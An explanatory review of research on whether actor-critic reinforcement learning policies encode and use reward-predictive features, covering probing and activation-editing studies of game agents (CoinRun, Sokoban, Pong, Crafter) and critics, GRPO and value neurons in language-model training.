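If the advantage is the return minus the critic's prediction for a state, that prediction changes individual policy updates but not the average policy gradient at that state. Suppose three actions give rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, and the agent tries the second. If the critic predicts 0.5, the advantage is 0.2 and the agent becomes more likely to repeat the action. If the critic predicts 0.9, the advantage is −0.2 and the agent becomes less likely to repeat it. Agents with these two critics will then collect different data.

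Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied this three-action problem in *Beyond variance reduction*, using the natural policy gradient, which rescales each update according to how strongly it affects the action probabilities. They compared the effects of subtracting two different *baselines* that produced the same amount of gradient noise. In PPO, the critic's prediction serves as the baseline. With the lower baseline, agents quickly committed to whatever they had tried, and some settled permanently on the action worth 0.7. With the higher one, every run they plotted reached the best action.

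Chung and colleagues also proved that the baseline with the least noise can leave an agent stuck on a worse action, while a noisier one leads to the best action with certainty. They found similar effects in multi-step tasks. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) similarly concludes that, for the same method, predicting value helps mainly by making updates less aggressive, and that the noise remains unbounded with or without it.

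PPO also learns from data produced by its own actions, so a critic can plausibly influence that data in the same way. This explains how the screens could differ between agents, but not why they would contain more value information when the critic is separate. Garcin and colleagues suggest that the critic biases the policy towards data that make the critic's own objective easier to optimize. They support this with the experiments on different critic objectives rather than deriving it from the algorithm.

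This influence usually made performance worse, but in one case another objective seemed to cancel it. Adding an advantage head to the PPO actor had no noticeable effect by itself, and adding MICo to the critic hurt performance, but doing both improved it sharply. The screens also contained less information about value.

### When value training helps the actor

Compression efficiencies also help explain why PPG and DCPG do well despite training the actor heavily to predict value. The agents in the table below have separate actor and critic networks unless marked otherwise.

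| Agent | Value information the actor extracts | Level information the actor extracts |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, shared network | 89.3% | 65.2% |
| PPO | 90.1% | 52.3% |
| PPO with MICo on the actor | 98.6% | 84.7% |
| PPO with dynamics prediction on the actor | 62.6% | 61.3% |
| PPG | 94.1% | 75.5% |
| DCPG | 92.3% | 76.4% |

PPG's actor extracts more level information than shared PPO's and still does better on unseen levels. Other benefits can therefore outweigh any harm from recognizing levels. Applying MICo to the actor raised both kinds of information and generally lowered performance.

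PPG's varied data could favour value information that holds across levels. Suppose a batch contains only a few levels, and those with blue backgrounds happen to be easy. The torso can reduce the value loss by learning to associate blue with a high return. If the batch covers many levels, both easy and hard ones will have blue backgrounds, so the background becomes less useful for predicting return and the distance to the coin more useful.

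Garcin and colleagues varied the amount of data in PPG's auxiliary phase. The actor's value information and PPG's scores rose only with larger, more varied batches, while the actor's level information rose mainly with the number of gradient steps. PPG's extra level information may therefore be a side effect of long training, and its gains may come from value information that applies to many levels. The claim about gains is an inference, because the four measures don't distinguish this kind of value information from the level-specific kind.

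The choice of what to predict may matter less than the variety of the data. Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, improved all three algorithms while hardly changing the four measures. Dynamics prediction tended to help PPG and DCPG but reduced the share of value information that the actor extracted, from 94.1% to 89.5% in PPG and from 92.3% to 80.9% in DCPG. An actor can evidently improve while its features become less informative about value.

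### Looking for value in a Pong policy

Dumas, Laurito and colleagues used probes to search for value inside a policy network, in an exploratory project posted on LessWrong. They trained PPO agents to play two-player Pong and mostly studied their most capable agent with separate networks.

The first experiment used supervised probes, trained on each layer to predict the critic's output for each screen. The probes could predict this value from the policy network's layers as well as from the critic's.

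They also tried an unsupervised method, adapted from *Contrast-Consistent Search*, which looks for a quantity that satisfies a known constraint and needs no labels. In Pong, one player's gain is the other's loss. If $s$ and $s'$ are the same moment from the two players' perspectives, their values should be opposite. The probe $f$ therefore minimizes

$$(f(s)+f(s'))^2 + \alpha\left[(1-|f(s)|)^2 + (1-|f(s')|)^2\right]$$

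The first term is zero when the two outputs are opposite. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, pushes them towards 1 and −1. Without it, the probe could make the first term zero by always returning 0.

This method found directions in the critic's late layers that resembled value. In the policy network, it found information about which side the ball was on and which side the ball was approaching.

The loss probably explains much of the unsupervised result. A probe that returns 1 when the ball is on the opponent's side and −1 when it is on the player's own side has a loss of zero, while a probe that correctly returns values of 0.3 and −0.3 has a loss of $0.98\alpha$. The loss therefore favours a probe that tracks which side the ball is on over one that correctly reports moderate values. The agent's critic also predicted nearly equal chances for both players until the ball had passed a paddle,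 so there was little value information to find during most of a rally. The unsupervised result is therefore poor evidence that the policy network lacks value information.

The supervised result is also limited because a probe could learn to calculate value from the positions of the ball and the paddles, even if the policy network never does so. Any competent Pong policy needs those positions, and the critic's output depends largely on them. Dumas and colleagues did not score their probes quantitatively. They also trained agents with a shared network but did not examine them, so the study can't show whether sharing makes value easier to decode.

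### Does the actor contain more than the state?

If an actor's features describe the state of the game, a probe may be able to predict value from that description. A useful control is to train the same kind of probe on the true state of the environment. If the probe trained on the features is no more accurate, the features may contain nothing about value beyond what the state provides.

*Hidden States as Value Gradients* (Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven, 2026) made this comparison with a recurrent actor and a recurrent critic, networks whose memory carries over from step to step. The PPO agents had to steady a simulated oscillating system while observing only part of its state. Leeftink and colleagues probed the actor's memory for the *value gradient*, which measures how the best achievable value changes when each part of the state changes slightly. In this kind of task, the best action depends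 more directly on the value gradient than on the value itself.

For most of the agents trained on reward alone, probes could decode the value gradient from the actor's memory about as well as from the true state. The memory probes explained between 73% and 91% of the variation in the gradient, depending on the design of the memory. A linear probe on the true state explained 87% along optimal trajectories, and Leeftink and colleagues recalculated this figure for the states that each policy visited. Compared with the recalculated figures, one of the six designs fell 14 points short, four were within about 2 points, and one was 5 points better.

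They then added a loss that trained the actor's memory to match the critic's value gradient, with a stop-gradient so that the loss didn't change the critic. The memory then predicted the value gradient clearly better than the state did in five of the six designs. For the GRU, a common design, the explained variation rose from 87% to 95%. The loss also raised returns on two simulated humanoid robots, though only marginally for the design that was best without it. A separate actor can therefore hold value-related information that a linear readout of the state misses, but in these experiments that mostly happened when the actor was trained to hold it.

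In *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026) studied language models that share no torso with a critic. They trained linear probes on the models' activations to predict the average reward that a model would earn on a prompt. The probes were competitive with a separate critic as large as the model, and often more accurate. The comparison was uneven, because the probes also received information from a sample response that this critic did not see.

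In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested language models on a small grid maze without training them on it. Linear probes on the models' activations could rank the possible moves by remaining distance to the goal. The probes also ranked moves correctly where an obstacle forced a detour. A rule that measured distance but ignored obstacles got these cases wrong, so it can't explain what the probes decoded.

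The choice of screens also needs a control. *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) examines agents in environments with a hidden automaton, a simple machine that moves between a few states, and probes their features for its current state. If an agent's behaviour keeps the automaton in one state on 90% of steps, a probe that always guesses that state is 90% accurate. The study therefore scores probes by how much of the gap between this baseline and perfect accuracy they close, so 95% accuracy would score 0.5. It also repeats the probing on random play, where the agent's habits cannot affect which states occur.

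A similar test would settle much of the question about Procgen. Researchers could pass the same fixed set of screens through a shared network and a separate actor, then measure the value information in each. If the separate actor's 37% advantage disappeared, the agent's choice of screens would explain it; otherwise, the separate actor's torso would have learned to extract more value information. On the evidence so far, giving the actor its own network does not make reward less decodable from the policy.

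## Does the policy use the features that predict reward?

A probe reads an actor's features without changing them, so the Pong probes could not show whether the policy used the value information they found. To learn which features a policy uses, researchers have to alter them and see whether its actions change.

### Three arrangements that a probe cannot tell apart

Suppose a probe accurately predicts the return from the features of an agent in the platform game. At least three arrangements could produce that result:

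- **The policy reads a reward estimate.** The torso works out how much reward to expect, and the policy head bases its choice on that estimate.
- **The policy and the critic share detectors.** The torso detects saws and coins. The critic combines these detectors into a prediction, and the policy uses the same detectors to decide when to jump.
- **The reward information is unused.** The critic relies on features that the policy head ignores.

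Detectors shared by the actor and critic already count as used by the policy, but a policy can respond to saws without predicting reward. To pursue reward, it would need to estimate where each action leads, because the value of the current screen is the same for every action.

### Shifting the direction the value head reads

When both heads are linear, the critic predicts $V = v \cdot h$ from the features $h$, and the gap between the logits of two actions is $z = w \cdot h$, plus a constant. The smallest change in the features that raises the prediction by $\Delta V$ is a step along $v$:

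$$h' = h + \frac{\Delta V}{\|v\|^2}\,v, \qquad \Delta z = \Delta V\,\frac{w \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

Choosing $\Delta V = -v\cdot h$ removes the component of $h$ along $v$. The researcher then measures how much the action probabilities change, and repeats the edit with random directions of the same length. With 512 features, a random direction typically has a cosine of about $1/\sqrt{512} \approx 0.04$ with $w$, so it changes the gap by about 4% as much as the most effective edit of that length.

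If a step along $v$ changes the policy's output no more than random steps do, the policy is not using the critic's estimate from these features. A larger effect could mean that the policy uses the estimate, but it could also come from detectors that the policy and critic share. Distinguishing these explanations requires another edit that changes the detectors without changing the prediction.

In this example, the features $h_1$ (a saw ahead) and $h_2$ (a coin in view) both equal 1. The agent chooses between jumping and going right. Every edit in the table has length 0.5.

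| Arrangement | Critic's weights $v$ | Logit gap for jumping | P(jump) before | Prediction raised by 0.25 | Features changed, prediction unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy reads the estimate | (−0.3, 0.4) | $2.5 - 5V$ | 0.88 | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| Shared detectors | (−0.3, 0.4) | $2h_1$ | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Reward information unused | (0, 0.5) | $2h_1$ | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.95 |

A step along $v$ raises the prediction and also weakens the saw feature, so it makes jumping less likely whether the policy reads the prediction or only the saw detector. Strengthening the saw and coin features together, so that their effects on the prediction cancel, distinguishes the two policies (last column). It has no effect on the policy that reads the prediction, but it makes the one that reads the saw detector jump more.

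A step along $v$ can also change the features differently from a real change on the screen. When a saw disappears from a real screen, the prediction rises, but the features move by (−1, 0), which is not the direction of $v$. Luo and colleagues, who probed language models for distances in a grid maze, designed an edit that addresses this problem. They compare matched observations in which a cell is either blocked or free, learn how the activations change as the decoded values change, and add those changes to the network's activations. For comparison, they use steps of the same size along the probe's own direction, along shuffled versions of the learned changes, and along random directions.

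A negative result also needs a control, because an edit might fail simply because nothing at that point in the network affects the action. *Knocked Off Course* (2026) examines robot policies whose features let a probe decode a rotation that the robot did not command. Adding three standard deviations along the decoded direction, or erasing that direction, barely changed how the robots turned. The study compares these edits with equal-sized edits along twenty random directions, and with steering along the direction that encodes the target's location, to check whether an edit at that point can change the turn at all.

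### Removing the saw detector from a CoinRun agent

In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues edited a PPO agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the agent dodges saws and enemies to reach a coin. The agent's policy and value function share all five convolutional layers and both dense layers, which lead to a final layer with ten outputs, nine for the actions and one for the value. Only the coin gives reward, so the value is roughly the probability of finishing the level.

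Hilton and colleagues found the features through the value output. If $A$ is the activations of the third convolutional layer on a given screen and $F$ computes the value from them, the contribution of each activation is

$$\left(\int_0^1 \nabla F(\alpha A)\,d\alpha\right) \odot A$$

where $\odot$ multiplies element by element. The contributions add up to the difference between the predicted value and the value the network would give if all these activations were zero. Hilton and colleagues then grouped the contributions into a few directions, which turned out to respond to saws, coins, enemies moving left, and the agent or enemies moving right.

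To blind the agent to saws, they took the saw direction $d$ and multiplied the next layer's weights by $I - dd^\top/\|d\|^2$, which deletes that direction from the layer's input. They made a second agent blind to enemies moving left, and ran each agent on 10,000 levels. The table gives the percentage of levels that each agent failed, by cause:

| Agent | Saw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
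|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blind to saws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blind to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |

Failures at saws became 34 times as common, and the other failures hardly changed. The second edit also increased failures at enemies moving right, probably because enemies can turn around. So the policy uses features that matter to the value prediction.

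The edit doesn't distinguish the other two arrangements as clearly, because it acts several layers below both heads. It therefore removes information about saws from both the value prediction and the policy's input. A policy that relied on predicted reward would also run into more saws if the prediction no longer fell when one appeared.

Shared detectors are still the better explanation, because dodging a saw depends on where it is. The convolutional layer has a separate activation for each part of the screen, which gives the policy the location it needs to time a jump. The critic outputs a single number, which can be low because of a saw on the left, an enemy on the right or a long way still to go, and these require different actions. A separate reward estimate for each action could let a policy dodge saws, but PPO's value loss doesn't train the network to produce those estimates.

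Errors in the value prediction weakly support the same conclusion. On one screen the network mistook a curved shape in the background for a coin, and the predicted value rose from 95% to 98%. On another it mistook the crouching agent for a saw, and the value fell from 94% to 85%. Neither error affected the agent's behaviour. A policy that depended heavily on the predicted value, or that shared the mistaken saw detector, should have reacted to the second error. But each error lasted for a single step, which Hilton and colleagues say was too brief to matter. The action probabilities on those two screens would therefore be more informative than the agent's later behaviour.

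The agent also had other ways to detect saws. When Hilton and colleagues made the saws invisible, the agent failed at them in 32.2% of levels. The edit had only about 39% as much effect. Further editing raised this to about 50% before it began to damage the agent's other abilities. The policy may therefore use saw features that contribute little to the value prediction.

### An actor that walks past what its critic values

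Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found an actor and critic that favour different places. They trained PPO agents on CoinRun levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to the end wall. When they put the coin in random places, the agents usually ran past it to the end of the level. According to the paper's appendix, the actor and critic are both small networks on top of the same convolutional network.

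Langosco and colleagues collected the critic's predictions for 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A map of which pixels affected the prediction highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The critic had apparently learned to associate reward with the wall rather than the coin.

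They then made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time. In the episode they plot, the critic's predicted value peaks around step 35, when the agent is just to the left of the wall, but the agent keeps moving right. A policy that moved towards the highest predicted value would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it after passing through. Langosco and colleagues conclude that the critic had learned "move to the wall" and the actor had learned "move right".

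The actor and critic shared a torso and received the same visual features, so their disagreement must come from how each learned to use those features. They can disagree because PPO never compares the policy with the critic's ranking of places. In training, every level ended at the coin beside the wall, so moving right and moving to the wall earned the same advantages, and training didn't favor either behavior.

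The experiment shows that sharing a torso doesn't make a policy follow its critic's estimates. It is less informative about ordinary levels, because the agent never went beyond the wall in training and the critic had no data for its predictions there. A policy might use a reward estimate on familiar screens and default to moving right on unfamiliar ones. Testing this would require altering the reward-predictive features on familiar screens.

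In an earlier version of the study, published online in 2021, Langosco and colleagues also looked inside a network, Hilton's published CoinRun agent. When they put it in levels with randomly placed coins, it ignored the coins, as their own agents did. On ordinary levels, a coin feature in this agent raised its value predictions. One network could therefore contain two of the arrangements, with a saw detector that both heads use and a coin detector that mainly affects the critic.

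Langosco and colleagues had used Hilton's attribution method on the modified levels too. There the coin generally no longer raised the predicted value, and they found no feature that detected coins regardless of the surroundings. Hilton, commenting on the post, agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the analysis of its features:

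- The agent had trained on the original CoinRun, which paints the agent's speed into a corner of the image. The modified levels came from a version that doesn't, so they were less familiar to the agent than Langosco and colleagues may have realized.
- Langosco and colleagues had used the modified levels both to choose the important directions and to measure their contributions. The coin direction might still have contributed to the value, but too weakly to be among those chosen. Hilton suggested choosing the directions on ordinary levels and measuring them on the modified ones.
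- If the coin's contribution did fall, the coin feature might respond less to coins in unusual places, or later layers might give it less weight. Hilton thought both were probably true.
- The example images for a feature show only the screens where it responds most strongly, so a feature that gives coins a small weight can look like a coin detector.

If the coin feature hardly responds to a coin in an unusual place, the agent may run past the coin because it fails to detect it. Its behaviour is then weak evidence of whether the policy would use the feature if it did respond. The permeable-wall experiment avoids these problems because it relies on the critic's output and the agent's movements, without requiring anyone to identify features.

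### Plans and values in Sokoban

The most detailed recent evidence comes from studies of agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which they push four boxes onto four targets. The agents cannot pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable. They use a recurrent network called DRC, in which three layers each run three times before every move. The network has no built-in search procedure or model of the game.

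*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) showed that DRC represents a plan and acts on it. For each square of the board, a linear probe can decode whether the agent will step onto it and from which direction, and whether the agent will push a box off it and which way. Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" at the squares of the short route, and its vector for the correct direction at the start of the long route. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

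They repeated the edits with random vectors of similar size, and measured success in 200 levels of each type:

| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The policy clearly uses the plan. But the random vectors often succeeded too, which is a reason for caution in any test of value features. For the agent's route, their success rates had standard deviations of 33 to 38 percentage points across five sets of vectors, so the result of comparing an edit with a single random direction could depend heavily on which direction was chosen.

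In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) studied a DRC agent whose policy and value heads are both linear layers on the same 256 features. They measured how well probes decoded several features and how often editing a feature changed the agent's action as intended. The table's decoding score, F1, accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and 100 is perfect.

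| Feature | Decoding score | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box's next push | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next move from each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box the agent will move next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target the agent will fill next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

In the best case, an edit counts as successful if it works for at least one alternative direction that does not get a box stuck. A probe could decode the next box slightly better than it could decode the agent's own direction, but editing either feature rarely had the intended effect. A high decoding score therefore does not guarantee that the policy uses the decoded feature.

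Value was the easiest quantity to decode. Linear probes on the whole board explained between 97.7% and 99.7% of the variation in the critic's output, depending on the layer. But Taufeeque and colleagues looked for separate values attached to competing plans and found none. They think the probes were indirectly counting the squares the agent would step on. Each step lowers the total reward by 0.1, so the length of the plan almost determines the value.

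*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker et al., 2025) traces how the same network builds its plan. A channel is a grid of activations with one number per square of the board. Of the network's 96 channels, 59 store paths. For example, high activation on a square in a "right" channel means that the agent will push a box right from there. Erasing what the path channels carried over from earlier steps lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels lowered it by 41.3%. Rewriting the box channels changed the agent's next move as intended in 86.3% of cases.

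They suggest that the critic probably counts the active squares in the path channels. If so, the Sokoban agent is a case of shared detectors, but the shared feature is a plan rather than a saw. The policy uses the plan to choose the next move, and the critic uses the plan's length to estimate value. The near-perfect value probes would then be detecting a by-product of planning.

The path channels still evaluate moves in their own way. Activation spreads forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets along possible paths. Walls produce negative activation that travels back along a path and weakens it, and the strongest path suppresses the alternatives. When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the negative activations to be positive, a neighbouring part of the plan that would have weakened stayed strong in 85.1% of cases for the channels representing distant moves and 48.9% for those representing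 imminent moves. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the activations to estimates of each action's return.

To test whether these activations track reward, researchers set up a level with two routes for a box, one of 13 squares and one of 7. They started the network with partial plans for both routes, each missing two squares. The agent took the longer route, although its six extra pushes added 0.6 in step penalties. When the long plan was missing three squares and the short plan two, the agent took the short route. The network normally takes short routes because it completes their plans sooner, not because it compares their penalties.

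So the policy can evaluate its options without using the critic's prediction, and can rank two routes in the opposite order from the reward. An experiment that altered only the direction the value head reads could miss this kind of evaluation.

### Negative value and death in Crafter

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) examines the critic of a PPO agent in the survival game Crafter. The agent gets a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 achievements, and gains or loses 0.1 whenever its health changes. Naderi and colleagues edited the observations and recorded how the predicted value changed. A diamond is useful only to an agent with an iron pickaxe, and in 95.6% of test cases the predicted value was highest for the state with both. The predicted value was also higher for a ripe plant than for an unripe one in 99.3% of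 cases.

Naderi and colleagues suggest that the critic's predictions also affect the agent's behaviour. The agent ended 69% of its episodes by walking into lava, and in 72% of those cases the predicted value was negative just beforehand. Late in an episode, with most achievements complete, the agent has little to gain and can lose health. Losing a health point now and regaining it ten steps later is worth $-0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.99^{10} \approx -0.01$, while lava ends the episode without a penalty.

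The policy could have learned to walk into lava without reading the critic's prediction. If walking into lava led to better returns than starving, the advantages would have made that action more likely regardless of which features the policy used. In 99.2% of cases the agent was low on food, water or energy, which the policy can read directly from the observation. In 28% of cases the agent entered the lava although the predicted value was not negative. Adding a penalty of 2 for dying stopped the behaviour, but it changed both the critic's targets and the policy's advantages, so it can't show which of them mattered. Giving the policy the same edited observations and recording its action probabilities alongside the predicted values would at least show where the policy and the critic respond differently.

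### The experiment still to do

None of these studies of game agents shifted activations along the direction that the value head reads and measured the effect on action probabilities. Hilton's CoinRun agent and the Sokoban agent are well suited to this test. In each, both heads are linear layers on the same final features, so the direction $v$ can be copied from the value head's weights without training a probe, and both networks' weights are public. On ordinary screens, a researcher could raise and lower the predicted value, compare the effect with that of many random directions, and then change the saw or plan features while holding the prediction fixed. For example, a CoinRun agent's chance of jumping might hardly change when its predicted value fell from 94% to 85%, but rise when a saw feature became stronger at the same predicted value. That result would be much better evidence for shared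 detectors than Hilton's two misread screens, though earlier layers might still contain some other estimate of reward.

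## What happens in language models, where the critic is usually separate or absent?

Most language models trained by reinforcement learning use either a separate critic network or no critic, so the policy network is not trained on a value loss. This makes them good for testing whether a policy needs value training to develop reward-predictive features.

### A policy over tokens

A language model writes one *token* (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It computes a score for every token in its vocabulary from the text so far, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. This already makes it a policy, where the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the torso is the stack of layers below the output scores.

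The reward usually comes once, at the end of the answer. On a maths problem, a program checks the final answer and gives 1 or 0. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as summarizing, a *reward model* trained on human judgments gives the score. *Hista and Numca* (2026) defines the value of a partial answer as the expected final reward if the model continues from there. When the reward is 1 or 0, this value is the probability that the final answer will be correct.

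Suppose a model solves a problem in 60% of attempts. In one attempt it finds a useful substitution, after which 85% of continuations would succeed, and then it drops a minus sign, after which only 20% would. An accurate critic would estimate values of 0.60, 0.85 and 0.20, giving one-step temporal-difference errors of +0.25 and −0.65. PPO can then reward the substitution and penalize the lost sign, even though both occur in the same failed attempt.

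### A value head on the language model

The critic that needs the least extra computation is a value head on the language model's own torso. Some early work on human feedback used one, but in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic a complete network of its own. They used PPO to train models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, and separated the networks to keep value function updates from partly destroying the pretrained policy early in training.

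A language model starts with features learned from a large amount of text. If it shares these features with a new value head, the head's random weights cause large errors at first, and the resulting gradients can change the features a lot in ways that have little to do with the task. This is less of a danger for a game agent, whose torso usually starts with random weights.

In an ablation, Stiennon and colleagues trained summarizers with shared and with separate policy and critic networks, and the separate networks clearly earned more reward. The reward came from the reward model, so the ablation doesn't show how much better people found the summaries. Using separate networks also let them start the critic from the reward model's weights. If they did so in the ablation too, some of the gain may come from a better critic rather than a better-preserved policy. Separate networks needed more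 memory, because the critic was as large as the policy.

Some recent projects share the torso again to save that memory. *CLaaS* (2026), which compares methods for training an 8-billion-parameter language model continually, gives its PPO agent a value head on the model's own torso. Sharing is also common in *vision-language-action models*, which extend a language model to take camera images and output robot movements. *π_RL* (2025) shares the torso of such a model to save memory. Sharing doesn't always damage a pretrained policy. *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (2025) compares the two layouts, and the policy earned about the same reward with a value head on its own torso as with a separate critic transformer. The separate critic made training 35% slower and raised GPU memory use from 44.4 GB to 81.3 GB.

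*ADAPT* (2026) trains a robot to navigate in the dark using sound and depth. Its actor and critic share layers, but a stop-gradient below the value head prevents the value loss from updating them. The stated concern is that the losses could interfere while the critic is still adjusting to the scale of the returns. Stiennon and colleagues separated the networks for a similar reason.

### Separate critics, large and small

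A separate critic can be smaller than the policy. In *Asymmetric Proximal Policy Optimization*, Liu, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter policy with two critics of 1.7 billion parameters each. They first tried a single critic with 0.6 billion parameters, which helped policies of up to 8 billion parameters improve, but less than a full-sized critic did.

Adding a second small critic and averaging the two predictions helped little at first. Both critics started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they made nearly the same mistakes. Liu and colleagues then split the sampled answers to each question between the critics, so that both trained on every question but never on the same answer. Their predictions then differed enough for averaging to help.

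The method also removes the policy's learning signal at tokens where the critics agree most closely, on the theory that little is left to learn there. It beat ordinary PPO by more than 6% with a 4-billion-parameter policy and by about 3% with the two larger policies. The small critics cut peak memory by 20% and each training step by about 20 seconds. They influence the policy only through the advantages and, to a lesser extent, by selecting which tokens count in its loss.

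Other projects change the timing of the critic's training. In one experiment, *TPPO* (2026) trains the critic for 200 steps while the policy stays fixed, so that the policy doesn't learn from an untrained critic's predictions. *Pretrain Value, Not Reward* (2025) trains a value model on human preference data before training the policy, then freezes the value model. It argues that once the preference data are complete, training a critic alongside the policy adds no new information about reward.

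### Comparing answers instead of predicting reward

Most recent methods for language models have no critic at all. Liu and colleagues call this choice largely pragmatic, because a critic as large as the policy is expensive and often inaccurate when one reward arrives at the end of a long answer. The best-known alternative is *Group Relative Policy Optimization* (GRPO). For each prompt the model writes $m$ answers, and the advantage of answer $i$ is its reward minus the group's average:

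$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} r_j$$

The usual version also divides by the group's standard deviation. If six of eight answers are right, the average is 0.75, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75 before this division. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt.

GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so it can't distinguish a useful substitution from a lost minus sign within that answer. It can still do as well as PPO. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) compared the two on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model for math, and found similar final performance, with GRPO slightly ahead.

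Groups have another cost. Choi and colleagues show that with $B$ answers in a batch and $m$ answers per prompt, the covariance of the gradient is

$$\text{Cov}(\hat{g}) = \frac{1}{B}\,\Sigma_w + \frac{m}{B}\,\Sigma_b$$

where $\Sigma_w$ is the variation among answers to the same prompt and $\Sigma_b$ the variation between prompts. Eight answers per prompt instead of one make the second term eight times as large, because the batch covers only an eighth as many prompts.

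The method, POISE, needs only two answers per prompt. The linear probes described earlier predict the expected reward from the policy's activations, and this prediction replaces the group average. Each answer's baseline comes from the activations of the other answer, since a baseline that depends on the answer it is applied to would bias the gradient. The prediction error trains the probes, and the policy learns from the resulting advantages. POISE did better than DAPO, a strong variant of GRPO, on a mixture of six kinds of reasoning task. A policy can thus contain enough information about its expected reward to replace a critic, even if its features were never trained with one.

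### Searching for value neurons

In the most detailed study of this information, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) asked which parts of a language model carry it. They use *neuron* to mean one coordinate of the hidden state, the list of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The list has 3,584 entries in the 7-billion-parameter model they edited.

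They trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,024 units to predict value from a layer's hidden state. During an answer, the probe learns to make its predictions at neighbouring tokens agree, and at the end it learns to match the reward of 1 or 0:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}), \qquad \delta_{\text{end}} = r - V(s_T)$$

The loss is the sum of the squared errors, with $\gamma$ almost exactly 1.

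Xu and colleagues then tested the probe at the end of the question, before the model had written anything. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the probe gives a higher prediction to a question the model goes on to solve than to one it fails. Random guessing scores 0.5.

They scored each coordinate's importance by summing the absolute weights connecting it to the probe's hidden layer, then removed the lowest-scoring coordinates and measured the AUC again. The AUC hardly fell even when less than 1% of the coordinates remained, and they named these *value neurons*. The pattern held for maths, science, programming and instruction-following tasks, and in Qwen, Llama and Phi models. A few coordinates are therefore enough for the prediction, but the removed ones could contain the same information.

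The value neurons' predictions were modestly accurate, with an average AUC of 0.67 across four models and two sets of questions. A linear probe on the whole hidden state averaged 0.60, and asking the model how confident it was averaged 0.52. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it predicted better than the value neurons on both sets. The 0.67 uses the best pruning level for each case, which may inflate it. At the end of a finished answer, the AUC was mostly above 0.8.

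Before the answer begins, the probe can only estimate how hard the question is for this model. Estimating how an attempt is going requires comparing several attempts at the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) sets up this kind of test and also compares its probes with a baseline that uses only how long the attempt has lasted.

### Removing the value neurons

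Xu and colleagues next set the top 1% of value neurons in one layer to zero, about 36 coordinates, and let the model solve the 500 problems of the MATH500 test. Without any edit it solved 75.2%. For comparison they removed the same share of coordinates chosen in four other ways:

| Layer edited | Value neurons | Random | Next-token neurons | Largest weights | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 76.4% | 74.6% | 74.8% |
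| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 76.8% | 61.6% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 77.4% | 75.4% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 75.2% | 75.0% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 76.4% | 71.6% | 65.8% |

The next-token neurons come from a probe with the same design, trained to predict the next token instead of reward. Wanda is a method that prunes weights based on both their size and the size of the activations they multiply.

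Removing value neurons in layer 2 also cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on ARC, a set of science questions, from 82.2% to 66.2%. Scores on two tests of factual recall changed little, with one rising from 42.6% to 46.2% and the other falling from 27.2% to 24.2%. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that the neurons might be specifically related to reward.

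The model clearly depends on these coordinates, but there are other explanations for this pattern. A maths solution is much longer than the name of a city, so it has more places to go wrong. Suppose the edit adds a 0.1% chance at every token of an error that ruins the answer. A 10-token answer would avoid such errors 99% of the time, but a 700-token answer would avoid them only about half the time, which is roughly the drop on MATH500. Xu and colleagues tested factual recall only in layer 2, where the edit did the least harm. In layer 5 the model solved almost nothing, not even the easy problems, which looks more like general damage than the loss of an estimate of success.

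Xu and colleagues call the removal tests preliminary and name two possible confounds. First, probes trained on different sampled answers might select different neurons. Second, the value neurons overlap with coordinates that have unusually large activations, which matters more for the removal tests.

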